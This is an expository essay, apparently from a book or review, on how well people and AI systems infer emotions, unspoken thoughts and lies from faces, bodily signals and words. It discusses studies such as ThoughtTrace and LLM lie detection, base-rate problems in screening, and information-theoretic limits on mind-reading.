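The best evidence on each side conflicts less than the long dispute suggests. Cowen and colleagues show that faces carry a good deal of information about specific emotions when researchers combine data from many faces. Barrett and colleagues' objection applies to reading one person at one moment, which is what most observers want to do. The evidence on such readings favours Barrett and colleagues for nearly every emotion except joy and amusement.

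### How the situation changes what people see

People seldom see a face on its own. Steward, Mewton and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, pooled experiments that showed people a face, a body or scene, and the two together. Their main analysis covered 752 results from 30 articles and measured how often viewers chose the label that researchers had assigned to the picture. Adding a cue that showed the same emotion raised agreement with that label by 12.6% on average, while adding one that showed a different emotion cut it by 29.1%. In one of the best-known experiments, viewers who saw a disgusted face on an angry body tended to call the face angry, although the experimenters had told them to concentrate on the face.

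Faces may seem to influence viewers more than bodies and scenes do because most experiments use posed, exaggerated faces, which are clearer than the bodies and scenes shown with them. Adding a face changed judgements of the context by 30.9%, while adding context changed judgements of the face by 14.2%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Steward and colleagues allowed for clarity and for whether the cues matched. Real faces can be far less clear. Viewers shown professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point couldn't tell winners from losers by the face alone, but they could when they also saw the body.

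All these figures are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers found signs that journals had favoured striking results. The figures also measure agreement with a label that other people chose for a picture, so they show how context changes viewers' judgements, but not whether it brings those judgements closer to what the person felt.

Psychologists have a formula for how observers combine the two kinds of evidence, and it closely resembles the one for inferring goals:

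P(emotion | face, situation) ∝ P(emotion | face) × P(emotion | situation) / P(emotion)

*Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (Han and Gratch, 2025) tested it on 100 videos of people playing a game for lottery tickets. Two players each choose whether to split a pot or try to steal it. A player who steals while the other offers to split gets everything. Each seven-second video shows a player learning the result. Some observers saw only the face, some read only a description of the game and the result, and others had both.

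Suppose a player who offered to split learns that her partner has stolen the pot, and she smiles. For simplicity, assume that joy and anger are the only possible emotions and are equally common overall. Observers who see only her face put the chance of joy at 80%, and those who know only the result put the chance of anger at 80%. The formula multiplies 0.8 by 0.2 for each emotion, so an observer who has both kinds of evidence should judge joy and anger equally likely.

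Han and Gratch found that people depart from this when a face is very expressive. For the most expressive third of the videos, 82% of the judgements that observers made with both kinds of evidence were closer to the face-only reading than to the situation-only one. For the least expressive third, the face and the situation had about equal influence. Han and Gratch therefore gave expressive faces more weight, by raising the face's probabilities to a power *w* and the situation's to 1 − *w*. With *w* at 0.9, the formula gives a 75% chance that the smiling player is happy. Over the 100 videos, this change raised the correlation between the formula's estimates of valence and observers' judgements from 0.74 to 0.87.

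Language models also estimate emotion better when they are given information about the situation. When GPT-4o mini was given a few frames of the face, its estimates of valence correlated with observers' judgements at 0.20. Adding the result of the game raised the correlation to 0.58, and also adding a score for how expressive the face was raised it to 0.68.

However, nobody compared these estimates with what the players said they felt. Someone who has just lost everything to a partner may smile broadly to save face, and because the smile is broad, observers will give it more weight even though it is misleading. A system that gives expressive faces more weight will match observers' estimates better, but could easily be less accurate about what the player feels.

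### Pulse, pupils and eyelids

A camera can also pick up signals that people hardly control and observers can't see. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the skin, where haemoglobin absorbs light, so the face darkens very slightly. Software can find the face in each frame, average the colour over the cheeks and forehead to reduce noise, and look for a rhythm within the range of human heart rates. This works best when the head is still and the light is steady. Near-infrared cameras can follow gaze, pupils and eyelids in the dark, and thermal cameras measure skin temperature.

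Signals such as heart rate and pupil size reveal how activated the body is more readily than which emotion someone feels. A heart rate of 110 is about as likely in someone who is frightened as in someone who is furious, is thrilled or has just run upstairs, so it does little to separate those explanations. Pupils widen with excitement, but also with mental effort and in dim light. An observer needs to know the situation to tell these causes apart.

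Simhon and colleagues offer the best evidence that such signals contain more than this. They filmed 110 Israeli students with colour, near-infrared and thermal cameras while the students watched videos meant to produce disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no emotion. They then tested whether a program trained on the other participants could identify which kind of video each student was watching.

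| Type of video | Program (% correct) | Human judges (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2 | 44.3 |
| Disgust | 40.9 | 44.3 |
| Fear | 39.8 | 19.1 |
| Amusement | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| Sexual desire | 59.5 | 17.3 |

The program's accuracy averaged 43.65%, compared with 20% for guessing. Ten judges who watched a sample of the face videos did about as well as the program on three categories but no better than chance on fear and sexual desire. The program therefore seems to have found something in the face that people can't see. Simhon and colleagues also argue that it detected more than valence and activation, because participants' ratings on those two scales explained only about 14% of the variation in its output, while their choices of specific emotions explained 42%.

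That argument is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had trained the program to sort faces into the same five categories, so its output would naturally follow those categories more closely than any other scale. They tested it on new people but on the same videos, so it may also have learned to recognise effects of the videos, such as the light from the screen on a face. The program was wrong more than half the time even though the conditions were very favourable, with students keeping their heads on a chin rest and watching five videos of the same kind in a row. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the type of video, although the students reported the intended emotion only 71.4% of the time.

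Tiredness is easier to detect by camera than emotion because sleepy people blink more slowly and their eyelids droop. Many driver-monitoring systems use a measure called PERCLOS, the share of time, usually over a minute or more, during which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. A system can also learn what a particular driver's eyes look like at the start of a journey and detect changes. Sunglasses, bright sun and glances down at the dashboard all cause errors, but few emotions or thoughts make someone's eyelids droop for several seconds. Engineers can also check the measure without relying on self-report, for example by comparing it with how often the driver drifts out of the lane.

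Even a good detector will give many false warnings, because drivers are alert most of the time. Suppose a system catches 90% of drowsy minutes and wrongly flags 5% of alert ones, and that the driver is drowsy for 2 minutes in every 100. It will correctly flag 1.8 minutes and wrongly flag 4.9, so only about 27% of its warnings will be right. Because sleepiness builds up over many minutes, however, the system can wait for several flagged minutes before sounding an alarm. This would not work for a flash of irritation, which passes too quickly. European Union law also treats fatigue and emotion differently, restricting emotion recognition at work and in schools but not counting fatigue as an emotion.

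Measuring how activated someone's body is doesn't reveal how activated they will say they feel. When Cowen and colleagues compared English-language and Japanese ratings of the same videos, the correlation was above 0.9 for many specific emotions but −0.07 for activation. People in different cultures seem to use the activation scale so differently that even a perfect reading of the pulse might not match their answers.

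### Felt and displayed emotion

The gap between what people show and what they report is clearest when researchers test the same kind of system against both. The speech model that El-Tawil and colleagues trained on observers' labels could reproduce observers' judgements of activation but not the speakers' own. They also tested models that used only the words, and none matched the speakers' judgements much better. On the unscripted monologues in MuSE, no model scored above 0.13 for agreement with the speakers' ratings of activation. For valence, most scored between about 0.26 and 0.34. None of the models used video, so adding it might improve the results.

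Training on self-reports didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained some of the models further on speakers' own ratings from IEMOCAP, the collection of acted conversations. This lowered the speech model's agreement on valence in the monologues from 0.26 to 0.04, presumably because the model had learned how actors sound.

Agreement on valence was much higher when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score the personal significance of what each speaker said from 1 to 5. In monologues that scored 5, agreement between the same model's valence estimates and the speakers' own ratings was 0.8. It fell to 0.49 at a score of 4 and was close to zero at 1 or 2. In the acted conversations, agreement was 0.7 at a score of 5 and 0.65 at 4. This pattern is plausible, since a listener can learn most of what they need to know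 about how a woman feels from her description of her father's illness, but not from her description of her commute.

The size of the effect is less certain. The same model rated significance and estimated the feelings, so a high significance score may partly reflect how easily the model can interpret a monologue. The researchers checked only a tenth of its scores by hand. Agreement scores also tend to be higher when feelings vary widely, and personal stories are probably often very happy or very sad. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but one would also expect this if very happy and very sad stories both scored high on significance.

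*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) found a similar gap in videos of people working with robots. In the first experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash and online observers described people's emotions in 36 clips in which a robot passed them objects or took objects away. In the second, 40 people packed bags of sweets with a robot that sometimes deliberately stopped too far away. The model described their emotions, and they wrote down their own. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were in meaning by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The model's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.860 to the observers' descriptions and 0.693 to the participants' self-reports.

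These numbers are not percentages of correct answers, and even a nearly empty description can score high. A much simpler system, whose output was often just "neutral person" followed by a list of objects, scored 0.771 against observers. When Hong and colleagues limited Gemini to a single emotion word, it scored 0.808, barely above the 0.799 of ordinary face-reading software. Much of Gemini's advantage over the simpler system therefore came from describing the rest of the scene.

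The drop from 0.860 to 0.693 also has several possible causes. The two experiments used different people and tasks. In the first, the observers had the same instructions as the model, to describe what "the human is expressing", so their sentences would naturally resemble its own. In the second, the participants wrote about themselves after the delivery. A fair comparison would need observers' descriptions and self-reports for the same clips. The result fits the idea that the model recognises displayed emotions better than felt ones, but it can't show how large the difference is.

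In the same experiment, the robot apologised for its mistake, and in one condition it adapted the apology to the emotion the model had described. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apology to a fixed one. The model's descriptions matched self-reports only slightly better among these 31 than among the other nine (0.697 against 0.678), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may like a robot that seems to notice their feelings whether or not it has read them correctly.

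If the face can mislead, an observer might do better by working out what the situation means to the person. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes*, using clips from films and other videos. In one clip, a customer in a shoe shop says he is going to steal a pair of shoes, and the employee stays friendly. The employee seems at ease, but he could lose his job over the theft, so he is presumably anxious and trying to hide it.

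The researchers picked 58 moments at which, according to their annotators, a character felt one emotion and displayed another. GPT-5 described each clip, and a second model judged that the description named the felt emotion in 50% of cases. The researchers then gave GPT-5 a written analysis of how the main people in the clip would see the situation, covering what was at stake for each, who had caused it, whether they could do anything about it and what the setting required of them. With this analysis, GPT-5 named the felt emotion in 60% of cases, and the share in which it mistook the displayed emotion for the felt one fell from 19% to 7%.

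With 58 moments, the improvement amounts to six more correct answers. GPT-5 had written the analyses from another model's detailed record of each clip, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra detail. When GPT-5 was asked to do the same analysis within its answer, without that record, it gave only one more correct answer than before. Results for a second model, Qwen3-VL, suggest that avoiding one kind of mistake can lead to another. With the analysis, its errors from confusing display with feeling fell from 27% to 2%, but its other errors and omissions rose from 33% to 47%.

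More importantly, the "felt" emotions were the annotators' interpretations. Film characters, like Sally, have no mental states to check against, and directors and actors deliberately show the audience what a character is hiding. The shop employee, if he was a real person, might have been amused. Li and colleagues also had two people answer 50 questions about whether and how characters were adjusting their expressions. They averaged 72 out of 100, compared with 42 for GPT-5. The people agreed with other viewers about what the characters felt more often than GPT-5 did, but the test didn't measure how well they would read a colleague who is hiding disappointment.

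When annotators judged that a character's expression matched the feeling, GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and the researchers' own system also wrongly labelled the expression as adjusted in 76% to 96% of cases, most often as holding the feeling back. Outside a film, such a system would label many calm people as hiding something.

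## Inferring unspoken thoughts and detecting lies

Around 1990, the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a test of how well one person can guess what another is thinking. It uses people who have just been filmed because, unlike film characters, they can report what they were thinking. It is now the most common test of its kind, and people do much worse on it than on multiple-choice tests.

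### How Ickes's test works

A camera records two people having a conversation. One of them then watches the recording, which pauses either at fixed intervals or whenever that person remembers having had a thought or feeling. At each pause, they write down what they were thinking or feeling. An observer, who can be the other person in the conversation or a stranger, watches the same recording with the same pauses and writes down a guess each time. Coders compare each guess with the report and give it 2 points if the content is essentially the same, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is different. The observer's score is the percentage of possible points earned. Someone who guesses seven thoughts, getting one right, one nearly right and five wrong, scores 3 out of 14, or 21%.

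Long-term couples do about that well. Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues (2016), in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, asked 155 couples in Belgium to spend 11 minutes discussing a disagreement, such as one about money or trust. The couples had been together for 12 years on average. The partners then sat apart while software paused the recording every 90 seconds. At each pause, they typed what they had been thinking and feeling in the previous ten seconds, and what they believed their partner had been thinking and feeling. Men scored 20.3% for their partner's thoughts and women 19.3%. The best scorer reached 55%, and some people scored zero.

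Thoughts may be hard to infer during an argument, because people sometimes have reasons not to know what their partner is thinking. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, describe a study of couples who discussed how attractive they found other people. Those who felt that this threatened their relationship were worse at reading their partners. Pausing every 90 seconds also means stopping at moments when someone had nothing very definite in mind, which would make their reports vague.

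Strangers can do even worse than couples. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) showed 326 White American students interviews with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. The students' guesses about the men's thoughts earned only 9% of the possible points, less than in earlier studies. Familiarity probably explains some of the gap between the students and the couples, since friends do better than strangers and observers generally improve as they see more of a person. But the students also faced a cultural difference and a stricter scale, which ran from 0 to 3 and gave full marks only to complete guesses with no errors.

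These percentages have no fixed chance level. During an argument about money, an observer who wrote "I'm annoyed that we're discussing this again" at every pause would earn some points without watching anything. A low score doesn't mean the observer understood nothing, because someone who identifies the mood but not the thought may get no credit.

According to Hodges and colleagues, psychologists have found few methods that make people better at guessing what others are thinking, with the possible exception of telling them how close their guesses were. They have also found few traits that reliably predict who guesses well. In the few studies that measured both, skill at reading facial expressions and body language was unrelated to skill at guessing thoughts.

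### Words and silent video

Where observers get their information helps explain that last finding. Hodges and Kezer describe an experiment in which some observers saw and heard a person, some only heard them, and some saw them but heard speech too muffled to understand. Those who only heard the person did about as well as those who also saw them, and both groups did clearly better than those who heard muffled speech. In 2007, the psychologists Judith Hall and Marianne Schmid Mast found the same and added a group who only read a transcript. The readers did worse than people who could hear the voice but better than people who watched silent video.

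A camera without a microphone is therefore a poor tool for finding out what someone is thinking. But people don't say everything they think. When coders compared what the nine men reported thinking with what they had said aloud, the average match was only 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3. One man said that he was trying to think of a word in English, and that was what he was thinking about. Another was thinking about a principle he had recently come up with, "don't follow yourself", when he said that he didn't like to describe himself.

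Even so, students whose guesses stayed closer to the men's words were more accurate. The words helped most when a man was saying roughly what he was thinking, but they also helped a little when he wasn't. One likely reason is that what people say usually reveals the topic on their mind, even when it doesn't reveal the thought itself.

Observers also rely on generalisations about the kind of person they are watching. Hodges and Kezer expected stereotypes to make the students less accurate, because American stereotypes of Middle Eastern men are often hostile, but stereotypes made them more accurate. When the researchers asked 60 other students to list the stereotypes they knew, the answers were milder than expected, with 25 neutral themes, 16 positive and 18 negative. An earlier study of new mothers had also found that stereotyped guesses, such as that they were short of sleep and loved their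 babies, were more accurate. A generalisation helps when it is true of the person being observed, but these guesses will fail for a new mother who is thinking about something unrelated to sleep or her baby.

Expertise can work in the same way. Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025), in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, give the example of a girl who labels a point on a number line 7/8 when the answer is 3/4. Her teacher knows that children often count every mark on the line instead of starting from zero, and so can work out how the girl probably got her answer. This example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, because no researcher collected a report of the girl's thoughts to compare with the teacher's inference. If observers are accurate because of their knowledge of typical thoughts and their attention to words, language models should be quite good at inferring thoughts, since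 they have learned from an enormous amount of text about how people think in ordinary situations.

### Language models reading transcripts

In *Reading between the lines*, a study from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. They compared the models' judgements of the speakers' emotions with those of 127 students, who either read the same transcripts or watched the videos. The models did as well as the students or better for both positive and negative emotions, even though they had only the text and some of the students could see and hear the speakers.

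Oded and colleagues conclude that words alone can be enough to judge emotion accurately, and that people may not make full use of them. This fits the experiments with muffled speech. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found that six language models averaged 81% on ordinary tests of emotional intelligence, against 56% for people. The study by Oded and colleagues is better evidence because it used stories from real people, whereas such tests mark answers against a key. But someone who has agreed to tell an emotional story is trying to convey a feeling, and much everyday speech is closer to routine description, such as an account of a commute.

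Judging an emotion is also a narrower task than naming a thought. In a common version of the task, a person watches their own video and moves a slider between "very negative" and "very positive" to show how they felt, and an observer uses the same slider to judge the person's feelings. The score is often the correlation between the two sets of ratings, so an observer who notices when the mood lifts and drops can do very well without knowing why. Hodges and Kezer give the example of a woman in a bar who feels good. She may be glad that a hard day at work is over or that the person next to her is flirting with her. The slider is in the same place either way, but an observer in Ickes's test has to choose between these two explanations and many others.

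Hodges and colleagues know of one study that gave observers both kinds of test, and the two sets of scores were uncorrelated. A system that beats people at rating emotions may therefore be no better than they are at guessing thoughts. The couples in Belgium, who had to name their partner's feelings in words without a scale, scored about 21%, hardly better than they did for thoughts. This suggests that the scale accounts for much of why emotions are easier to judge, although couples in the middle of an argument are not a fair comparison for students listening to a story.

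### ThoughtTrace

The largest test of whether AI systems can infer specific thoughts appeared in May 2026. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people online and had each of them use a chatbot for two tasks of their own choosing, for up to ten minutes per task. The chatbot ran on one of 20 language models. As they chatted, participants wrote notes, which the chatbot couldn't see, on why they had sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The study collected 2,155 conversations with 10,174 reported thoughts.

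The researchers then asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to infer the thoughts from the conversations. When inferring a user's reason for sending a message, a model saw everything up to and including that message. When inferring a user's reaction to a reply, it also saw the user's next message, if there was one. Another language model rated each guess from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real thought, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap.

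| | Reasons for sending a message | Reactions to a reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

Because the scale starts at 1, an average of 2.93 is slightly less than half the available range. This can't be compared with the 20% that couples scored, because the tasks differ too much. A message follows directly from the reason for sending it, whereas a passing thought during an argument may have nothing to do with what anyone is saying. There are also no scores for people on the same conversations, so we can't tell whether a friend of the user reading them would have done better than the models.

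Two examples show how GPT-5.4 misread users' thoughts. One user asked how to start a motorcycle and, after a long explanation of the switches, asked whether "it" was a must for a rider's licence. GPT-5.4 inferred that the user wanted to know if the licence test covered the switches, but the user was worried about getting arrested or having an accident while learning alone. Another user asked for a quick meal before going to the gym, then mentioned not having a microwave. GPT-5.4 inferred that the first answer had partly disappointed the user, but the user had been delighted by how detailed it was.

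A third user asked for a three-day exercise plan and received one padded with nutrition advice. The user then asked for a five-day diet, and Gemini reasonably inferred that the user was satisfied. In fact, the user was irritated by the unrequested advice, but it is hard to see how any observer could have worked this out from the text. Jin and colleagues make the more general point that several reasons or reactions usually fit the same conversation, and the right one often depends on circumstances the user never mentions.

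In the same set of conversations, users expressed dissatisfaction with 1,000 replies in their notes but revealed it in their messages for only 450. Such unspoken complaints can help developers improve their models. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite the replies that users had disliked, then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to prefer the rewritten versions. On a standard test of following instructions, its win rate rose from 22.5% to 43.6% when the rewrites relied on users' messages, and to 48.1% when they relied on users' thoughts.

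The three models also predicted users' next messages better when they were given the users' reported thoughts. A language model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 for similarity to the real message. The average score was 21.6 with the conversation alone and 30.6 with the thoughts as well. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most, from 21.3 to 35.5. In one example, a user who received a very long itinerary for Paris noted that it was "too much data". Without the note, the models predicted that the user would go on to discuss dates, budgets or interests. With it, they predicted a request for a shorter list, and the user did ask for the top three things to do.

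A score of 30.6 is still low, given that the models had the user's own account of what they were thinking. People choose which thoughts to act on. One user noted that a reply had too many bullet points but never complained about them, and all three models predicted the user's next message less well with the notes than without. The improvement might also be smaller outside the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that having to write down a thought can sharpen it, and someone who has just written "too much data" may be more likely to say so.

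The models worked only from text, so ThoughtTrace can't show what a camera would add. The experiments with muffled speech suggest it would add little to a user's words. Reactions might be an exception, because the messages revealed so little about them and a grimace at an overlong reply could be useful evidence. However, the emotion someone displays can differ from the one they feel.

### How well people and AI systems detect lies

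Users who kept quiet about a bad reply were mostly getting on with their task, whereas a liar is trying to create a false impression. To detect a lie from behaviour, an observer has to infer that the speaker believes something other than what they are saying, even though the speaker is trying to prevent this.

People detect lies with an average accuracy of about 54%, where guessing would give 50%, according to research cited by Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, found almost the same figure for AI. They gave four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 700 statements from five collections: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each model judged every statement under each of seven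 theories of lying, once with a short summary of the theory and once with the summary plus passages from the research behind it. Of the 39,200 judgements, 54.6% were correct, and the extra passages made no difference to accuracy.

Even 54.6% overstates how well the models did. About 59% of the statements were true, mainly because few of the students in the interviews had cheated, so a program that always answered "truthful" would have been right 59% of the time. The models' average did not exceed 59% with any of the seven theories. If truths and lies count equally, the models' accuracy was about 53%.

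The theories did change how suspicious the models were. Truth-default theory, which Levine developed, holds that people are mostly honest and mostly believe each other. Models using it accepted 88.7% of true statements but caught only 12.8% of lies. Another theory holds that honest people offer details that someone could check, while liars avoid them. Models using this theory caught 78.3% of lies but accepted only 39.4% of true statements. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when they had no real evidence, but did little to help them tell lies from truths.

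Results also depend heavily on the collection of statements. Miah and colleagues tested several systems on three of the five collections that Markowitz and Levine used, and *DecepGPT* (2026) introduces a system built specifically to detect lies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. About half the statements in each of the three collections are lies.

| | Courtroom clips | Opinions about friends | Hotel reviews |
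|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models, using the theory that did best overall (Markowitz and Levine) | 55.6 | 51.7 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o, shown some labelled examples (Miah and colleagues) | 79.6 | 55.7 | 74.5 |
| Best language model after training on text from the same collection (Miah and colleagues) | 75.2 | 66.6 | 92.3 |
| Small neural network trained on silent video (Miah and colleagues) | 82.1 | 54.1 | – |
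| *DecepGPT* | 87.8 | – | – |

There are good reasons to doubt the results in the first and third columns, which on their own might suggest that AI can already detect lies well. The results in the middle column are much weaker.

### Why high scores may not carry over

The hotel reviews show one of the problems most clearly, because the true reviews came from sites such as TripAdvisor and the false ones came from people whom researchers had paid to invent a stay. A system can therefore score well by recognising how paid writers write, which has little to do with how a dishonest guest would write. The fake reviews do resemble each other. Miah and colleagues found that about seven of the ten reviews most similar to a given fake were also fake. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), which tested several kinds of model on written lies, also raises the suspicion that models rely on quirks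 of a collection. The models performed well on some collections but worst on one in which people argued for claims they didn't believe. Models may have no usable cues when a collection lacks such quirks.

The opinions about friends come from 80 people who followed instructions to tell the truth or lie about someone they liked or disliked. They had little to lose if nobody believed them, so they may not have behaved like someone lying to the police or to a spouse. The statements also contain a lot of ordinary vagueness, which language models tend to treat as suspicious. In one test, Llama 3.1 cited vagueness as a reason for its verdict on 16 of these statements. It labelled all 16 as lies, but 11 were true.

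The courtroom clips are real and the stakes were high, but nobody knows for certain which speakers were lying. The researchers who assembled the collection labelled statements by the outcome of the trial, so a defendant's statement is generally labelled a lie after a guilty verdict and true after an exoneration. These labels still depend on observers' judgement, and juries make mistakes. Guilty people also say many true things. A system that reproduced the labels perfectly would have learned to predict who gets convicted, which only partly overlaps with who lies.

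The collection is also very small. According to *SVC 2026* (2026), which describes a lie-detection competition, it has 121 clips of 56 people, averaging 28 seconds each. Each clip accounts for 0.8 percentage points of a system's score, so DecepGPT's lead over the next-best system, which scored 86.7%, is little more than one clip. With about two clips per person, a system can also learn to recognise faces, unless researchers keep the people in the training and test clips separate. The settings could give away the answer too. Some clips show statements by people helped by the Innocence Project, which works to free the wrongly convicted, and these are presumably labelled as true. Others come from famous cases, such as the trial of Jodi Arias, whose outcome a language model may have learned in training.

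Miah and colleagues offer a more optimistic explanation for the success of lie detection from silent courtroom video. They suggest that unrehearsed lies produce brief facial expressions and movements that staged lies don't, and that a network processing ten frames a second can detect them. Large video models process fewer frames and miss a lot. One described a woman as making minimal hand gestures when human annotators had recorded complex ones. Without special training, two such models scored 51% and 52% on the silent courtroom clips, about chance. Miah and colleagues' explanation could be right, but the network could also have got its result by learning to recognise people and places.

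A better test is to train a system on some collections and try it on another. In a test of this kind with three collections of lies from laboratories and game shows, DecepGPT's accuracy ranged from 57.2% to 63.5% and averaged 60.1%. That is above the human average, but far below the 87.8% it scored in the courtroom.

Most of these systems are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may judge the same statements more accurately. However, the tests exclude evidence and confessions, which Markowitz and Levine describe as the two best ways to catch a liar. A student's false denial of cheating may sound the same as a true one, but a recording of the student looking at the answers would show that it was false. A capable AI system with access to someone's messages, receipts and location could plausibly catch many lies by checking claims against these records, without needing to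 read the person's face.

### When liars are rare

In most of these tests about half the statements are lies, which makes a detector look far more useful than it would be in most real settings. If an organisation screened 1,000 people, of whom 10 were lying, a detector that was right 80% of the time for both liars and honest people would be expected to flag 8 liars and 198 honest people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
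|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Total | 206 | 794 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 8 of the 10 liars but also flags 198 honest people, so only about 4% of the 206 people it flags are lying. If half of the 1,000 people had been lying, 80% of those flagged by the same detector would have been liars. This matters for any plan to screen a large, mostly honest group, including the people who run AI systems.

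An interviewer with the human average accuracy of 54% would flag about 461 people, of whom 5 or 6 would be lying, so the chance that a flagged person is a liar would rise only from 1% to 1.2%. For half of the flagged people to be liars, the detector would have to be right 99% of the time. No system in these studies comes close to that, in or out of the courtroom.

Testing the 206 people again would help less than the first test did, because an honest person who looked nervous or spoke vaguely the first time will probably do so again, especially after learning that they failed. Even if the errors in the two tests were unrelated, about 46 people would remain, of whom 6 or 7 would be lying. Checking the facts behind each statement would work better, and 206 statements are easier to check than 1,000. The organisation would still investigate 198 honest people to find 8 liars, and it would have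 missed the other two.

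## Limits that hold for any observer

Better AI systems will probably guess thoughts and detect lies more often than the ones in these studies, but even a perfect observer would face two limits. A person's behaviour may contain too little information about their mental state. Different combinations of wants, beliefs and habits may also produce the same behaviour, so no amount of watching could tell them apart. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

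### How much information behaviour contains

Suppose the woman who patted her pockets at the front door is having one of eight thoughts, all equally likely as far as an observer knows. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and because three tosses have eight possible results, the observer starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between her thought and her behaviour, written I(thought; behaviour), is the average number of bits the observer's uncertainty falls by after seeing the behaviour.

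If the observer can learn about the thought only through the behaviour, then:

I(thought; guess) ≤ I(thought; behaviour)

A larger model or more careful thought can find information about a mental state that a weaker observer missed in the same behaviour, but the data-processing inequality means that neither can add any. "Behaviour" here means everything the observer has to go on, including context.

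Fano's inequality turns missing information into a minimum rate of error. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain how to combine the two inequalities to prove limits on every possible method of guessing. If *e* is the share of guesses that are wrong and M is the number of possible thoughts, then:

H(thought | guess) ≤ H₂(e) + e × log₂(M − 1)

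The left side is the uncertainty that remains about her thought after the guess. On the right, H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is correct. The last term allows for the uncertainty about which other thought she had if the guess is wrong.

If the woman's behaviour carries 1 bit of information about her thought, at least 2 of the original 3 bits of uncertainty remain. With eight thoughts, the inequality becomes 2 ≤ H₂(e) + 2.81e, which is true only if the error rate *e* is at least 0.373, so any observer will be wrong at least 37% of the time.

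Even that is the best case, because the error also depends on how her behaviour relates to her thoughts. The behaviour carries 1 bit in each row of this table.

| How her behaviour is related to her thought | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| Each thought has its own gesture, which she makes 63% of the time; otherwise she makes one of the other seven at random | 37% |
| She says the thought aloud one time in three and otherwise gives nothing away | 58% |
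| She smiles at the four pleasant thoughts and frowns at the four unpleasant ones | 75% |

In the last row, an observer who only had to say whether the thought was pleasant would always be right. This helps explain why people find it easier to rate someone's mood on a slider than to name what that person is thinking.

Real thoughts are also far more varied than eight. For large numbers of equally likely thoughts, Scarlett and Cevher give a simpler and slightly looser formula, in which I is the information in bits:

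e ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

With a million possible thoughts and behaviour that carries 10 bits, any observer will be wrong at least 45% of the time.

More evidence lowers the minimum error. With eight thoughts, it falls to about 14% if the behaviour carries 2 bits and to zero if it carries all 3. A longer record can supply the extra bits, but if the observations vary independently of each other once the thought is fixed, together they carry at most the sum of what each carries alone. If each second of the woman's expression carries 0.1 bits, an observer would need at least 30 seconds to be certain of the thought, and could learn at most 0.3 bits about a thought that lasts three seconds. Long recordings therefore help much more with inferring lasting goals than passing thoughts.

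Context can also make uninformative behaviour informative. In the kitchen example, a step to the left gives 0.28 bits of information about which drink the woman wants if the observer knows where she thinks each drink is, and none otherwise.

Repeating the same evidence does not make it stronger. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) considers AI systems that draw on a personal archive, including summaries written by earlier models. It points out that copying a claim through five summaries need not create five independent sources. A system that counted each summary separately would become more confident in the claim without any new evidence.

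Nobody has measured how much information a face, a voice or a day of someone's life carries about their thoughts, so we don't know how close today's observers are to the limit. The couples' low scores for guessing each other's thoughts don't show where the limit is, because the couples may have missed a great deal of the information available to them.

### Different wants behind the same behaviour

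Suppose the observer knows exactly what the woman would do in every possible situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the observer still could not work out what she wants without assuming something about how she chooses.

They describe a person as a combination of two things. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner turns those numbers into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, habits and biases. The resulting behaviour across all situations is the person's policy:

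planner(reward function) = policy

The observer knows the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward function. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Here are three explanations for why a woman always chooses coffee over tea.

| | Value of coffee | Value of tea | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever she wants most |
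| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever she wants least |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes coffee regardless of what she wants |

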